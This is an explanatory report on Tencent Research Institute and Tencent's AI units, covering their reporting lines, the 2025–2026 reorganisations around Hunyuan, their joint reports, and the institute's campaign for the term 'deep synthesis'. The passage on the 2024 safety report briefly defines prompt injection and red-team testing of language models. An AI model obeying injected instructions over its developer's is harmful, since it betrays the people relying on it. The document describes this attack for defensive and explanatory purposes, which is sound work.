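# Tencent Research Institute and Tencent's AI units: AI Lab, Youtu Lab and Hunyuan

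## What are these units, and who answers to whom?

Tencent is a Chinese internet company best known for the messaging app WeChat. It started in 1998 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. According to its report on sustainable social value, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, more than a billion people use its social platforms, and it also sells games, advertising, cloud computing and financial technology.

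Tencent Research Institute studies law, policy, economics and the social effects of technology, but does not build models. Other units of the company develop Tencent's AI. Hunyuan (also written "Hy") is the name of both Tencent's family of large models and the team that builds them. A large model, usually called a foundation model in English-language writing, is trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. Youtu Lab works on computer vision, and Zhuque Lab, a security laboratory, tests AI systems for weaknesses. Tencent AI Lab was the corporate research laboratory until March 2026, when it ceased to exist.

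### The research institute

Tencent used the name "Tencent Research Institute" for an engineering organisation before giving it to the think tank. In October 2006 Tencent (2006) announced that it would spend more than CNY 100 million on the institute, which opened the following year under Tencent's chief architect, Zheng Quanzhan. It had campuses in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and six laboratories, for storage, data analysis, multimedia, Chinese language processing, distributed networks and wireless technology. The laboratories were to work on technology that Tencent would need in two to five years. The data analysis laboratory, for example, was to work on classifying users so that Tencent could personalise its services. Neither the 2006 announcement nor the one for the opening mentions law or public policy.

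Apart from the name, little connects today's institute with that one. An undated HKUST biography, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, credits Guo Kaitian with leading the formation of Tencent Research Institute and gives his title as chairman. Guo is a law graduate who joined Tencent in 2002, and his responsibilities since September 2007 have included public policy, legal affairs and public relations. Co-chief technology officer Xiong Minghua, chief executive Ma Huateng (Pony Ma) and Zheng were behind the engineering institute, whose announcements don't mention Guo. Tencent probably reused the name for a second body, but it is unclear what became of the six laboratories, so some administrative continuity is possible.

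The biographies of the institute's leaders don't include the think tank's founding year, but it was operating by 2015. A speech that year by Si Xiao (Jason Si in English), published on its website, listed him as the institute's secretary-general and as general manager of Tencent's Public Strategy Research Department (Si, 2015). Si, who has a doctorate in law, still runs the institute.

That second title matters for the reporting line. Stanford Law School's *14th Annual Stanford E-Commerce Best Practices Conference*, from 2017, includes a biography of Brent Irvin, Tencent's general counsel, in English and Chinese. In the English version, Irvin oversees "public policy" along with litigation, privacy and compliance. In the Chinese version, "public policy" is replaced by "public strategy research", the name of Si's department. By 2019 Si was dean of the institute, general manager of Public Strategy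 Research and director of public policy, according to a later Stanford Law School speaker page. FOSI's *Jason Si*, an undated profile from a family online safety organisation, also lists him as vice general legal counsel of the whole group.

In the late 2010s, the head of the think tank also ran Tencent's public policy work from inside its legal department. Si probably reported to Irvin, and Irvin to Guo, but this is inferred from job titles and no organisation chart confirms it. Si has since become a vice president of Tencent, and it is not public whom he now reports to.

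Nor is the institute's budget. An author note on the bookseller Porchlight Books' page for *Caict* describes the institute as a "public strategy research unit of Tencent" that uses the company's products and data, so Tencent presumably funds it. The CNY 100 million of 2006 went to the engineers and doesn't indicate what the think tank costs.

### Si Xiao's two posts

CUHK LAW's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a biography from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes Si as in charge of Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. Outside the company, according to the biography, he supervises students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, holds research fellowships at two universities in Hong Kong, sits on the council of the China Law Society and edits a journal, *Internet Frontiers*. He also started Tencent's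 "Tech for Social Good" project, whose Chinese name is now a company slogan. Audiences may therefore meet him as a scholar, a research institute director or a Tencent executive.

In September 2024 the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* published *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* ("Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice") by the director of Tencent Research Institute (Si, 2024). The affiliation under Si's name is the institute alone, and Si's vice presidency appears only in a note at the end. Most of the article presents Tencent's products. It reports that Hunyuan outperforms GPT-4 Turbo on Chinese-language tests and that nearly 700 of the company's internal services already use the model, and it describes customers in medicine, advertising and government. It then recommends how the state should support and regulate large models. The article shows that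 the institute's director speaks publicly for Hunyuan, but it does not show that the institute has any say over Hunyuan or describe how the two work together.

One of the recommendations concerns value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values. In China the term can also cover conformity with official values. In Chinese regulation, the field the institute knows best, the 2022 rules replaced the word "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", which means using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has drafted most of the country's binding rules on algorithms and generated content.

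Si's two posts also overlap in contracts and at events. Si signed Tencent's partnership with CUHK LAW on AI legal research as both vice president of the group and director of the institute, and the agreement included a forum on internet law in the institute's name. In May 2026 the institute and the University of Hong Kong held a public conference on living with AI, where Si gave a keynote. HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026) lists three case studies of organisations using AI, including one on WorkBuddy, Tencent's office assistant.

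### The technical units before the reorganisation

Tencent's AI units developed separately, and their fields overlapped. Wu Yunsheng, who had joined the company in 2007, built Youtu Lab from scratch in 2012 to work on image processing and recognition. Tencent AI Lab followed in 2016. The business school IMD describes its subjects as machine learning, language understanding and, again, computer vision. The two labs shared at least one senior scientist. Yu Dong, a speech recognition specialist who joined in 2017, was deputy director of AI Lab and chief scientist of Youtu. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) says that Yu also contributed to Hunyuan.

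Tencent unveiled Hunyuan in September 2023. According to another account from IMD, Tencent set up two departments for large models in May 2025, one for language and one for multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. Earlier that year, it had moved Yuanbao, the chat assistant that runs on Hunyuan, to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, its division for cloud computing and business customers. The people who built the model therefore worked in a different part of the company from those who ran its main consumer app.

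### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Tencent reorganized the infrastructure and data work that supports its models and put a newcomer in charge. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) lists three new departments: AI Infra, AI Data and Data Computing Platform. The Key Executives, drawing on the internal announcement, counts only two as new and describes AI Data as the old data platform renamed. AI Infra builds the systems for training and running large models, and Data Computing Platform handles large-scale data and machine learning. Tencent dissolved the older Machine Learning Platform department and moved its staff to the new teams. All these changes took place within the Technology and Engineering Group (TEG), whose president is Lu Shan.

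The newcomer was Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher still in his twenties. Tencent made him chief AI scientist in the office of the chief executive and president, and head of both AI Infra and the language-model department. 零态LT (2026) writes in *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* that Yao reports directly to Tencent's president, Martin Lau (Liu Chiping). According to this admiring column, Yao found that the old team had mixed test questions into the training data to climb the rankings, and Lau agreed to his proposal that top management ignore leaderboards for at least a year after the next model came out.

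The HY 2.0 model came out on 5 December 2025. Pandaily presents it as an early result of the overhaul, which is hard to believe given the dates. The first major release under Yao came seven months later.

Tencent next announced, in an internal notice on Friday 20 March 2026, that it would disband AI Lab, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). Only the lab's centre for collaboration between industry and universities survived. Some of the staff moved to the Hunyuan team under Yao. Jiang Jie, the vice president who had overseen the lab, gave up that role, and the head of the multimodal department was to report to Lu Shan. The headline's description of the lab as folded into Hunyuan is therefore slightly oversimplified. Cheng says in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* that the core research staff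 went to the language-model department, but where everyone else went is unknown.

Youtu's head, Wu Yunsheng, lost responsibility for some products in the same week, though the evidence is thinner. GMT8 Press' *Tencent Cloud's AI business has been adjusted* (2026) cites Chinese media reports that Tencent Cloud had moved three products from Wu to Wang Huixing, its chief technology officer. Part of a training platform's business and staff would reportedly move gradually to the team that rents out basic computing. The article does not name the three products, and Tencent Cloud had not responded to questions about the changes.

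It still describes Wu as responsible for Youtu Lab, which was not among the things transferred. That is the latest public information on Youtu's position. The lab appears to remain a computer-vision unit of the cloud business, under a manager with a smaller portfolio than before. It is not publicly known whether the July changes at Hunyuan, which also works on images and video, took anything from Youtu.

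Tencent released Hy3 on 6 July 2026. Later that month it merged its language and multimodal departments into a single foundation-model department under Yao. Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) links the merger to the company's weak position in multimodal AI. The announcement is usually dated 24 July, but Dong (2026), writing that day in *腾讯混元组织架构再调整*, reported news of it from the day before. Tencent said it wanted to make research and coordination more efficient and to explore the limits of a model that handles every kind of input. The merger also simplified the reporting lines. Since March, the multimodal side had apparently reported to Lu Shan, while Yao reported to Lau.

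More personnel changes followed within weeks. Citing a single unnamed person close to the company, Wu and Li (2026), in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan's Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*, report that the role of Bo Liefeng, the former multimodal head, would probably change, and that Tian Yonglong, another researcher from OpenAI, might lead that work in practice, under Yao. In September Yao also took over the AI Data department, which put him in charge of the models, the computing systems and the data.

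On 28 August Tencent (2026) released a preview of its next model, Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and a context window (how much text it can take in at once) of more than a million tokens. The full version followed on 4 November, when Tencent (2026) promised to publish within days the model's weights (the trained numbers that let others run it themselves) and its system cards (documents that describe a model and its testing). The weights came out on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Yao and the team took questions on Reddit the next day. Yicai's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that they said the next generation would be much larger.

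### Links between the institute and the technical units

The lines of authority at the end of 2026, as far as they are public, look like this.

| Unit | Who runs it | Next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Research Institute | Si Xiao, director; Guo Kaitian, chairman (undated) | Not public; older biographies point to the legal and policy function |
| Hunyuan | Yao Shunyu | Martin Lau, president |
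| Youtu Lab | Wu Yunsheng (as of March 2026) | Tencent Cloud, part of the group under Dowson Tong |
| AI Lab | Dissolved; one university-liaison centre kept | Not public |

There is no documented reporting line between the institute and any technical unit. The institute and Hunyuan share no known manager below the top of the company, and there is no public record of staff who work for both. Such overlaps did exist among the technical units, as Yu Dong's two posts show, and the press noticed them. The lack of similar reports about the institute is only weak evidence that it has no such overlaps, because Tencent publishes no full organisation chart and reporters follow model builders far more closely than policy researchers.

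A committee would be the other obvious link between the institute and the AI units, but Tencent's published AI principles, a natural place to name one, do not mention any. They commit Tencent to "safety red lines" and to a mechanism for finding and responding to risks during research, deployment and operation. They do not specify who sets the red lines or who can stop a release, and they do not mention the institute. An internal body with institute members could still exist.

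The visible contacts are looser. Si wrote an article on Hunyuan, an institute conference had a Tencent product on its programme, and there is a series of joint publications, meaning reports and books that name both the institute and a technical or product unit as authors, editors or publishers.

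## What has the institute published with the technical units?

The institute published at least three reports with Tencent's technical or product units in 2023 and 2024. Two forecast trends in large models, and one covers the models' safety and ethics. The institute may also have published three older titles with the technical units, but the credits are unconfirmed. These are a 2017 book on AI as a national strategy, apparently by the institute, AI Lab and a state research academy; a 2019 report on technology ethics, apparently with AI Lab; and a 2022 report on explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer). The technical units' part in two 2020 texts on deepfakes is also unconfirmed.

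The most recent possible joint publication with the technical units is a report on AI and organisations, which the institute released in May 2026 at its conference with the University of Hong Kong. The university's announcement does not list the report's authors, so the institute may have written it alone.

| Date | Publication | Tencent units besides the institute | Outside partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
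| 2017 | Book on AI as a national strategy | AI Lab (unconfirmed) | A state research academy (unconfirmed) | AI and national policy |
| 2019 | Report on technology ethics | AI Lab (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Ethics of new technology |
| 2022 | Report on explainable AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Understanding how models reach their answers |
| July 2023 | Report on ten trends in the large-model era | Tencent Cloud | Tongji University | Technology, applications and society |
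| January 2024 | *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* | Hunyuan, Zhuque Lab | A Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University laboratory | Security, testing and value alignment |
| Mid-2024 | *Ten Trends in Large Models 2024* | Youtu Lab, Tencent Cloud Intelligence, Qingteng | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Computing, applications, open models and alignment |
| May 2026 | *From Super Individuals to Super Teams* | Unconfirmed | The University of Hong Kong's law faculty co-hosted the launch | How AI changes organisations |

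### The trends reports

The institute, Tongji University and Tencent Cloud released the earlier trends report on 7 July 2023, according to *Tencent report discusses impact of AI* (Wang, 2023). In the preface, Si Xiao wrote that the new AI was making progress in creative work as well as in solving complex problems, and that people should rethink its impact. Wu Yunsheng, who runs Youtu Lab but appeared as a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, said Tencent had announced a large-model product in June and wanted to offer other industries solutions with more commercial value. The report came out within weeks of that announcement and two months before Hunyuan. It is unclear how the three partners divided the writing.

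The 2024 report is about the "machine external brain", meaning models that people use to extend their own thinking. The institute produced it with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Youtu Lab, Tencent Cloud Intelligence and Qingteng, Tencent's education programme for entrepreneurs. Wu runs both Youtu Lab and Tencent Cloud Intelligence. Si wrote the first of the report's three prefaces and Wu wrote the last. Both are on the editorial board, and three of its six most senior members work for Tencent Cloud.

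The ten chapters list their authors without affiliations, so each unit's contribution has to be inferred from the subjects. The chapter on manufacturing, by Liu Jun, Liu Yong and Wang Chengjie, probably came from Youtu, since it deals with a specialised problem in computer vision. Factories usually inspect products with small models built for one task, which need more than a hundred product photographs for each type of defect. Collecting the data typically takes eight weeks or more. A general multimodal model could replace some of that work, but it usually handles images of less than a million pixels and is good at recognising objects larger than about 100 by 100 pixels, while a factory defect may take up only a millionth of the picture.

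The chapter describes a partial remedy in which a high-resolution image is cut into tiles and the model is given the tiles along with a shrunken copy of the whole image. It also predicts that factories will adapt general models with small samples of their own data, using techniques that adjust only some of a model's parameters. It estimates that this can reduce the specialised data needed by 90 per cent. A policy institute would be unlikely to produce this material without engineers.

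Other chapters look more like the institute's own research. Yuan Xiaohui's chapter on open-source models uses a dataset the institute compiled of more than 100 models released since 2017. Yuan counts over 50 Chinese organisations contributing open models, and over 100 abroad. Yuan argues from this that open models will reduce costs for small firms, suit industries with sensitive data and make it easier for engineers, ethicists and lawyers to examine safety together. The counts support the claim that open models are spreading, but they are not evidence about safety.

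Tencent's products appear in many of the report's forecasts. The computing chapter predicts clusters of 100,000 AI chips. According to the chapter, Tencent's own network, Xingmai, can connect that many, and its machine-learning platform, Angel, trains 2.6 times as fast as mainstream frameworks. The games chapter uses the example of GiiNEX, an AI Lab engine that reportedly cut a city-modelling task from five days to 25 minutes. Wang Shu, who wrote the chapter, ends by asking for more recognition of the games industry as a testing ground for AI. The technical case is reasonable, since Google DeepMind also trains agents in games, but Tencent is a games company and the GiiNEX figures are its own.

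In the preface, the most openly promotional part, Wu advertises three Tencent Cloud products for building applications and credits Youtu with more than 1,600 AI patents and more than 800 papers at leading conferences. The report closes with short comments from investors and company founders, several of them Qingteng alumni. One investor, Zhu Xiaohu, advises companies to start with a small use that shows financial results quickly. These pages are evidently meant for business readers at least as much as for regulators.

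### The safety and ethics report of January 2024

The *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* dates from 29 January 2024, and its subtitle is about leading large-model innovation with responsible AI. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, lists the institute's co-authors in *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) as a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University laboratory, Hunyuan and Zhuque Lab, a security laboratory. A later Chinese citation puts Zhuque Lab first, ahead of the institute and Hunyuan. If that order follows the title page, Zhuque Lab may have led the work.

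A large part of the report concerns ordinary computer security. Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, summarises its advice in two stages. Before launch, a developer should protect the model's source code, the users' software, the connections, the servers and the infrastructure beneath them. After launch, the developer should focus on whatever outsiders can reach, such as web pages, apps, programming interfaces and the mini-programs that run inside other apps. Much of this advice would apply to any large online service. As the security laboratory, Zhuque Lab probably wrote this material, with Hunyuan's engineers describing their own systems.

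Adversarial testing is more specific to language models. Testers act as attackers and try to make the model produce something harmful or reveal something it should keep private. One reference for this is a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international security group. The list includes prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text a model reads so that it follows them instead of the developer's. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* says that the Tencent report highlighted this list and that a later report from a state research academy also cited it.

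The best account of Tencent's own testing is in the trends report that Si introduced later in 2024. Cao Jianfeng, a researcher at the institute, wrote its chapter on alignment, which refers back to the January report. Cao lists four practices at Hunyuan: safety evaluation with prompts, attack-and-defence exercises, protection of source code and protection against infrastructure vulnerabilities. In a prompt evaluation, testers send the model difficult or harmful requests and assess the answers. In the exercises, the attackers are called the "blue army", the Chinese equivalent of a "red team" in English. Cao says Tencent also works on security at every stage from a model's design to its retirement, and helps write national and industry standards.

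For the value alignment part, Anderson mentions four approaches:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and further training rewards the kinds of answers that scored well.
- Scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise models on tasks that are too hard or too numerous to check unaided.
- Intervention in the training data, for example by removing harmful material before the model learns from it.
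- Explainable AI, which would let people inspect the reasons for an output.

The institute probably supplied most of this part. Cao's later chapter covers the same ground and adds the approach of the American company Anthropic, which gives a model written principles and has it score its own answers against them. The universities may also have contributed on alignment or attacks. Ding (2024) also made alignment the headline subject of a second newsletter issue on the report, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*.

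The general policy advice is that governments, companies and universities should keep working on safety, build systematic ways of evaluating it and make models more transparent. Cao later asked for policy guidelines, industry standards and technical specifications that support alignment. The descriptions of Hunyuan's practices are claims about one company's conduct and would need different evidence, such as test results or an outside review.

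Cao's chapter gives figures only for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and scored 40 per cent higher on tests of factual accuracy. Cao lists Hunyuan's safety practices and concludes that the model has a fairly complete set of safety capabilities, but does not say how often its safeguards fail. Cao also describes how Anthropic and OpenAI assess a new model's most serious risks and delay its release if those risks exceed a threshold, but the list for Hunyuan includes no such threshold. Cao presents safety as a core competitive strength of the product, so the chapter is partly a sales argument, though the listed practices may still be accurate.

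### Si Xiao's article on Hunyuan

Si alone wrote the 2024 journal article, but it relies on technical detail that must have come from Tencent's engineers. The article appeared under the theme of giving companies the main role in scientific and technological innovation, and Si presents Hunyuan as a case of "independent innovation", a standard phrase in Chinese industrial policy.

Si's case starts with the model's design. An ordinary large model uses all its parameters for every piece of text, which takes a lot of computation. A mixture-of-experts model has many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time, so it can be very large without a matching increase in computation. Si credits OpenAI with making this work in GPT-4, which the article describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts. Tencent then built its own mixture-of-experts model at the trillion-parameter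 scale. For video, Hunyuan used the same type of architecture as OpenAI's Sora. By Si's own account, then, "independent" means that Tencent built its own versions of basic designs that came from elsewhere.

The stronger claim to independence concerns the underlying infrastructure. Si reports that Tencent's network costs 70 per cent less than InfiniBand, the main foreign alternative, and that Angel halves the computing cost of training models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Tencent's memory management is also supposed to make good use of less powerful chips. Angel cut the time the image model takes to generate a picture from ten seconds to three or four. These gains are plausible, and useful to a company with limited access to the best chips.

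Si's evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest. None of the twelve entries in the bibliography documents a Tencent system, and most are surveys of language models or material on Google's Gemini. Hunyuan's first place among Chinese models does come from a named benchmark, SuperCLUE-V, which tests models that handle images as well as text. Hunyuan scored 71.95, slightly below GPT-4o. But Hunyuan's old team was later accused of training on test questions, which is a reason for caution about its rankings from that period, even though the accusation doesn't single out SuperCLUE-V.

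The article also gives examples of Tencent's AI in use. A medical model at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai writes more than 500 check-up summaries a day, and the hospital accepts over 96 per cent of them. Astronomers working with Tencent have found 30 pulsars in data from China's FAST radio telescope. The astronomy work involves image analysis and purpose-built algorithms, so it is a better example of the range of Tencent's AI than of Hunyuan.

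Si makes five recommendations. The first is that the state give leading model companies priority in data and computing power, with separate help for small firms. Second, it should open more public data and attract foreign AI specialists, perhaps with a "technology green card". Third, it should promote models for particular industries. Fourth, Si wants an AI law to serve development and argues that existing rules on content and data security are enough. Fifth, the state should support value alignment while avoiding what Si calls blind exaggeration of possible future risks.

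To support its advice to the government in this article for a national science journal, the institute reused some material from the trends report, which it produced with Tencent's product units. The request for guidelines, standards and technical specifications on alignment closely matches Cao's wording in the report. Both texts include the claim that Angel trains models 2.6 times as fast as mainstream frameworks, and a nearly identical sentence by Si about people who use models to become "super producers" or start one-person companies.

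### What each side gains

The institute gains technical detail it would struggle to produce alone, such as the manufacturing chapter and the figures on Angel. It also gains examples from a working company, which most academic writers on AI policy lack. This could make its recommendations more practical. Outsiders also learned at least something about Tencent's security methods from the safety report.

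The product units benefit by reaching readers who would probably ignore a brochure. Wu's preface presented three cloud products to readers who had come for a forecast, and Si's article presented Hunyuan to readers interested in national science policy. University partners lend further credibility. The terms of the units' cooperation are unknown, so it is unclear whether they ask for this publicity or the institute simply uses the most readily available examples.

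Abroad, Tencent Research Institute got most of the credit for the safety report. ChinAI attributed it to the institute alone in both of its February 2024 headlines, and again when discussing the state academy's report. Readers who rely on such headlines could mistake Zhuque Lab's security work for the institute's own, and might overestimate the institute's technical expertise.

### Joint work since AI Lab closed

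Some cooperation with product teams continued after Tencent dissolved AI Lab in March 2026. The conference in Hong Kong took place two months later, with more than 300 guests, according to HKU Faculty of Law. The programme included the WorkBuddy case study and the release of *From Super Individuals to Super Teams*, which continues the 2024 report's theme of "super producers". This does not show that the institute published anything new with Hunyuan or Youtu.

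AI Lab's closure may have mattered little to this work, because the lab was no longer an obvious partner. It did not co-produce the 2024 trends report, and it is not known to have co-written the 2023 trends report or the safety report. By then the institute was working with Tencent Cloud, Youtu, Hunyuan and Zhuque Lab, all of which outlasted AI Lab.

None of the three confirmed joint reports is a technical paper, which would describe a method or an experiment in enough detail for other researchers to assess it. Si's article appeared in an academic journal, but it summarises results and presents no experiment of its own. It is unclear whether institute staff have co-authored technical papers with Tencent's laboratories. Finding out would require checking the author lists of Youtu's 800 or more conference papers and of the papers from Hunyuan and the former AI Lab.

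## Do the institute's positions follow Tencent's commercial interests?

In the best-documented case, a campaign to rename deepfakes, the institute's position suited Tencent but also had some merit. Three questions help to judge such cases:

- Does the position suit Tencent?
- Do people with no stake in Tencent hold it too?
- Has the institute taken a position that costs Tencent, or changed its view when the business changed?

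A position that suits Tencent proves little by itself about whether the institute follows the company's interests, since an analyst with no ties to Tencent might reach the same conclusion. Agreement from outsiders shows that the position is reasonable, but not why the institute took it. Positions that go against Tencent's interests, and reversals that coincide with changes in those interests, would be much better evidence, but they are hard to find.

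### The campaign for "deep synthesis"

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit poster who, in late 2017, used AI to put female celebrities' faces on performers in adult films. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how deepfakes came to the attention of Chinese regulators. In February 2019 a clip from an old television series went viral after an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's. The face-swapping app Zao came out that August and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese app store. By November the CAC and two other agencies had banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video.

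Tencent owns streaming platforms, a film studio and online games, all of which could use generated faces, voices and scenes. In May 2020 the institute published a report on AI-generated content, subtitled "Deep Synthesis's First Year of Commercialization". In it, the institute called the use of "deepfake" for all such content "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. It also described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, and predicted that commercial applications could take off that year.

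The institute discussed the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, reviewed American, European and Chinese rules, and looked at ways to detect fakes. But it concluded that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society" and doesn't threaten world order. It said governments should be tolerant and prudent and should not rush to regulate.

Tencent made a similar argument in its AI white paper two months later. Si launched the paper on 10 July 2020 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference as vice president of Tencent and dean of the institute, but signed its preface only as head of the institute. In its key findings, the white paper describes entertainment and digital content as the main field for deep synthesis. In one section heading, Tencent asks lawmakers and regulators to take account of international competition and the technology's economic and social value, and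 to encourage early trials.

MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* quotes the white paper as calling deepfake technology "highly creative and groundbreaking" and advising regulators to "be prudent". The white paper also had a sales purpose. It accompanied the release of Tencent's machine-learning platforms for industries including entertainment and broadcasting, according to *Deepfakes for Good*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The summary adds that the white paper accepted the need for regulation against abuse.

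Sheehan attributes the May report to the institute alone, and the preface and contents of the white paper credit no technical unit. Si did mention Youtu Lab's software for spotting people without masks and AI Lab's farming trials in Liaoning province in the launch speech. The labs' engineers may have supplied material without being credited.

The institute kept promoting the new name. On 13 July 2020, its website carried an article headlined with the claim that "AI deep synthesis" had entered China's Civil Code for the first time. This presumably refers to the clause on likeness rights, which legislators had drafted after the face-swapping scandal. In Sheehan's translation, that clause bans infringement by "using information technology fabrication". The institute was apparently applying its own neutral term to a law with harsher wording.

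### How the term reached the rules

Official texts did not adopt the term at once.

| Date | Text | Term for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | The institute's report on AI-generated content | Deep synthesis |
| July 2020 | Tencent's AI white paper | Deep synthesis |
| December 2020 | Communist Party Central Committee's plan for law-making up to 2025 | Deepfakes |
| January 2022 | The CAC's draft rules | Deep synthesis |
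| November 2022 | Final rules | Deep synthesis |
| March 2025 | Measures on labelling | AI-generated synthetic content |

Sheehan's evidence for Tencent's influence is mainly the timing. The term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the institute's report, and it came into some use in policy debates over the next eighteen months. The CAC then put it in the title of its draft rules, translated by DigiChina as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The regulator used the word "deepfake" only in an accompanying article, where it explained that the rules were a response to the Central Committee's call for action.

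Nobody outside the process knows how the term got into the draft. The CAC has limited technical and legal expertise on AI, so it consults widely. More than a hundred experts may contribute to a single regulation, some with informal comments and others by drafting passages, and the CAC doesn't always publish their names. Sheehan suggests Tencent's government relations staff may have lobbied for the term, or regulators may have picked it up after it had spread.

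Companies had at least one other way to reach the CAC. In January 2020 a technical committee that worked for it asked them to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send recommendations. Tencent could have made its case there, though there is no evidence that it did.

Sheehan's summary goes further than his analysis supports. In it, he credits Chinese technology companies with "successfully nudging regulators" towards the milder term, but in the body of the paper he calls the term's route into the draft a mystery. Pure coincidence is unlikely, because the term was so rare and the institute had devoted a whole report to it. Still, the evidence does not show who persuaded the CAC, or whether anyone at Tencent did so directly.

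### The wider scope

The CAC approved the final rules on 3 November 2022 and issued them on 25 November with the ministries for industry and public security. They took effect on 10 January 2023, according to the official text. They cover even text and virtual scenes. Providers must review users' prompts and the results, put a digital watermark on all generated content and add a visible label if the content might mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or other biometric features, the provider must remind users to get consent from the person whose features they edit. Companies that only provide technical support to such services must also carry out security assessments and register their algorithms.

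Regulators had previously concentrated on deepfakes, mostly face swaps. The institute grouped face swaps with many other kinds of generated media to show how useful the technology could be, and the CAC then adopted the name and a similarly broad definition. Sheehan therefore thinks the report may have partly backfired by contributing to a broader, if somewhat less severe, regulation. But the CAC may have planned broad rules all along.

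Either way, Tencent got a gentler term, but the rules were still broad. Their definition covered text generation ten months before Tencent unveiled Hunyuan. Cai reports in *China publishes white list of deep fake providers to preserve national security* that Tencent was among the owners of the 41 entries on the CAC's first list of algorithms filed under the rules.

The labelling duties have grown since then. A technical standard clarified the watermarking requirements in 2023. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated synthetic content, which took effect that September. The measures require labels that people can notice and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They apply to platforms that distribute content as well as services that generate it, so they affect both WeChat and Hunyuan.

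People still use the older, harsher word "deepfake" for harmful uses, although "deep synthesis" became a legal category. In September 2026 an institute of the state news agency Xinhua published an article on the escalating risks of "deepfakes", which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarises in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

### Was the institute right?

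The position plainly suited Tencent, and the commercial interest became more obvious later. For an undated report on digital humans (computer-generated people who present programmes or serve customers), Tencent Research Institute, Tencent Cloud Intelligence and a partner called Chuangye Heima interviewed dozens of companies and found that the industry was maturing. Tencent Cloud also sells digital humans. Bell describes the service in *Tencent Cloud Launches Deepfake Generator*, a short item based on other news reports, whose headline uses "deepfake", the word the institute had tried to replace. Bell puts the price of a custom digital human at roughly 1,000 yuan and says that Tencent wanted to use the service for live-streamed advertising.

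Outsiders support the institute's choice of the term "deep synthesis". Sheehan, who describes the conclusions as convenient for Tencent, considers the term more neutral and appropriate for the whole range of AI-generated content. He calls the report well-researched and technically sophisticated. Ma Lixia and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, use "deep synthesis" for the general technology and "deepfake" for its destructive use. But they wrote after the rules came into force, so they may simply have adopted the official term.

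The case for going slowly on regulation has less outside support. Ma and colleagues assess the social risk from deepfakes in China as medium to high, and they list incomplete legal regulation among the problems. Their assessment doesn't refute the institute's 2020 advice, because the technology improved a great deal in between. But the institute presented that advice together with the argument that "deepfake" is a poor name for film dubbing or virtual clothes-fitting. This made going slowly sound more reasonable, though someone could accept the point about the name and still want faster regulation.

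The institute does not appear to have changed its position. In the 2024 article on Hunyuan, Si still argued that existing rules on content and data security were enough. Tencent also had an interest in light regulation throughout those four years, so the consistency is weak evidence about whether the institute is independent.

### Copyright

Tencent has conflicting interests in copyright. It develops AI models, so it would benefit from being free to train on other people's work, but it also owns games and video and would benefit from rules that make rivals pay to train on them.

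Tencent has already won an important case on the ownership of AI output. In a 2019 case, it sued Shanghai Yingxun Technology for infringing the copyright in an article written by Dreamwriter, Tencent's article-writing software. Li Yu (2023), in a Japanese journal article, describes the judgment as the first in China to recognise AI-generated text as a protected work. The court considered both the article's form and the process that produced it, and gave the rights to Tencent.

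Chinese scholars disagree about whether the law should protect AI output. Li Yang and Xing Hetong (2024) compare it to photography and find originality in how the user chooses and arranges prompts. Yu Wenwen (2022) would leave it in the public domain, because copyright exists to encourage human authors. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, finds that Chinese courts and scholars increasingly favour protection. In one prominent case, a court protected an AI image because the user had revised it many times through prompts and settings. Cao opposes the trend and proposes compensating the people whose work trains the models.

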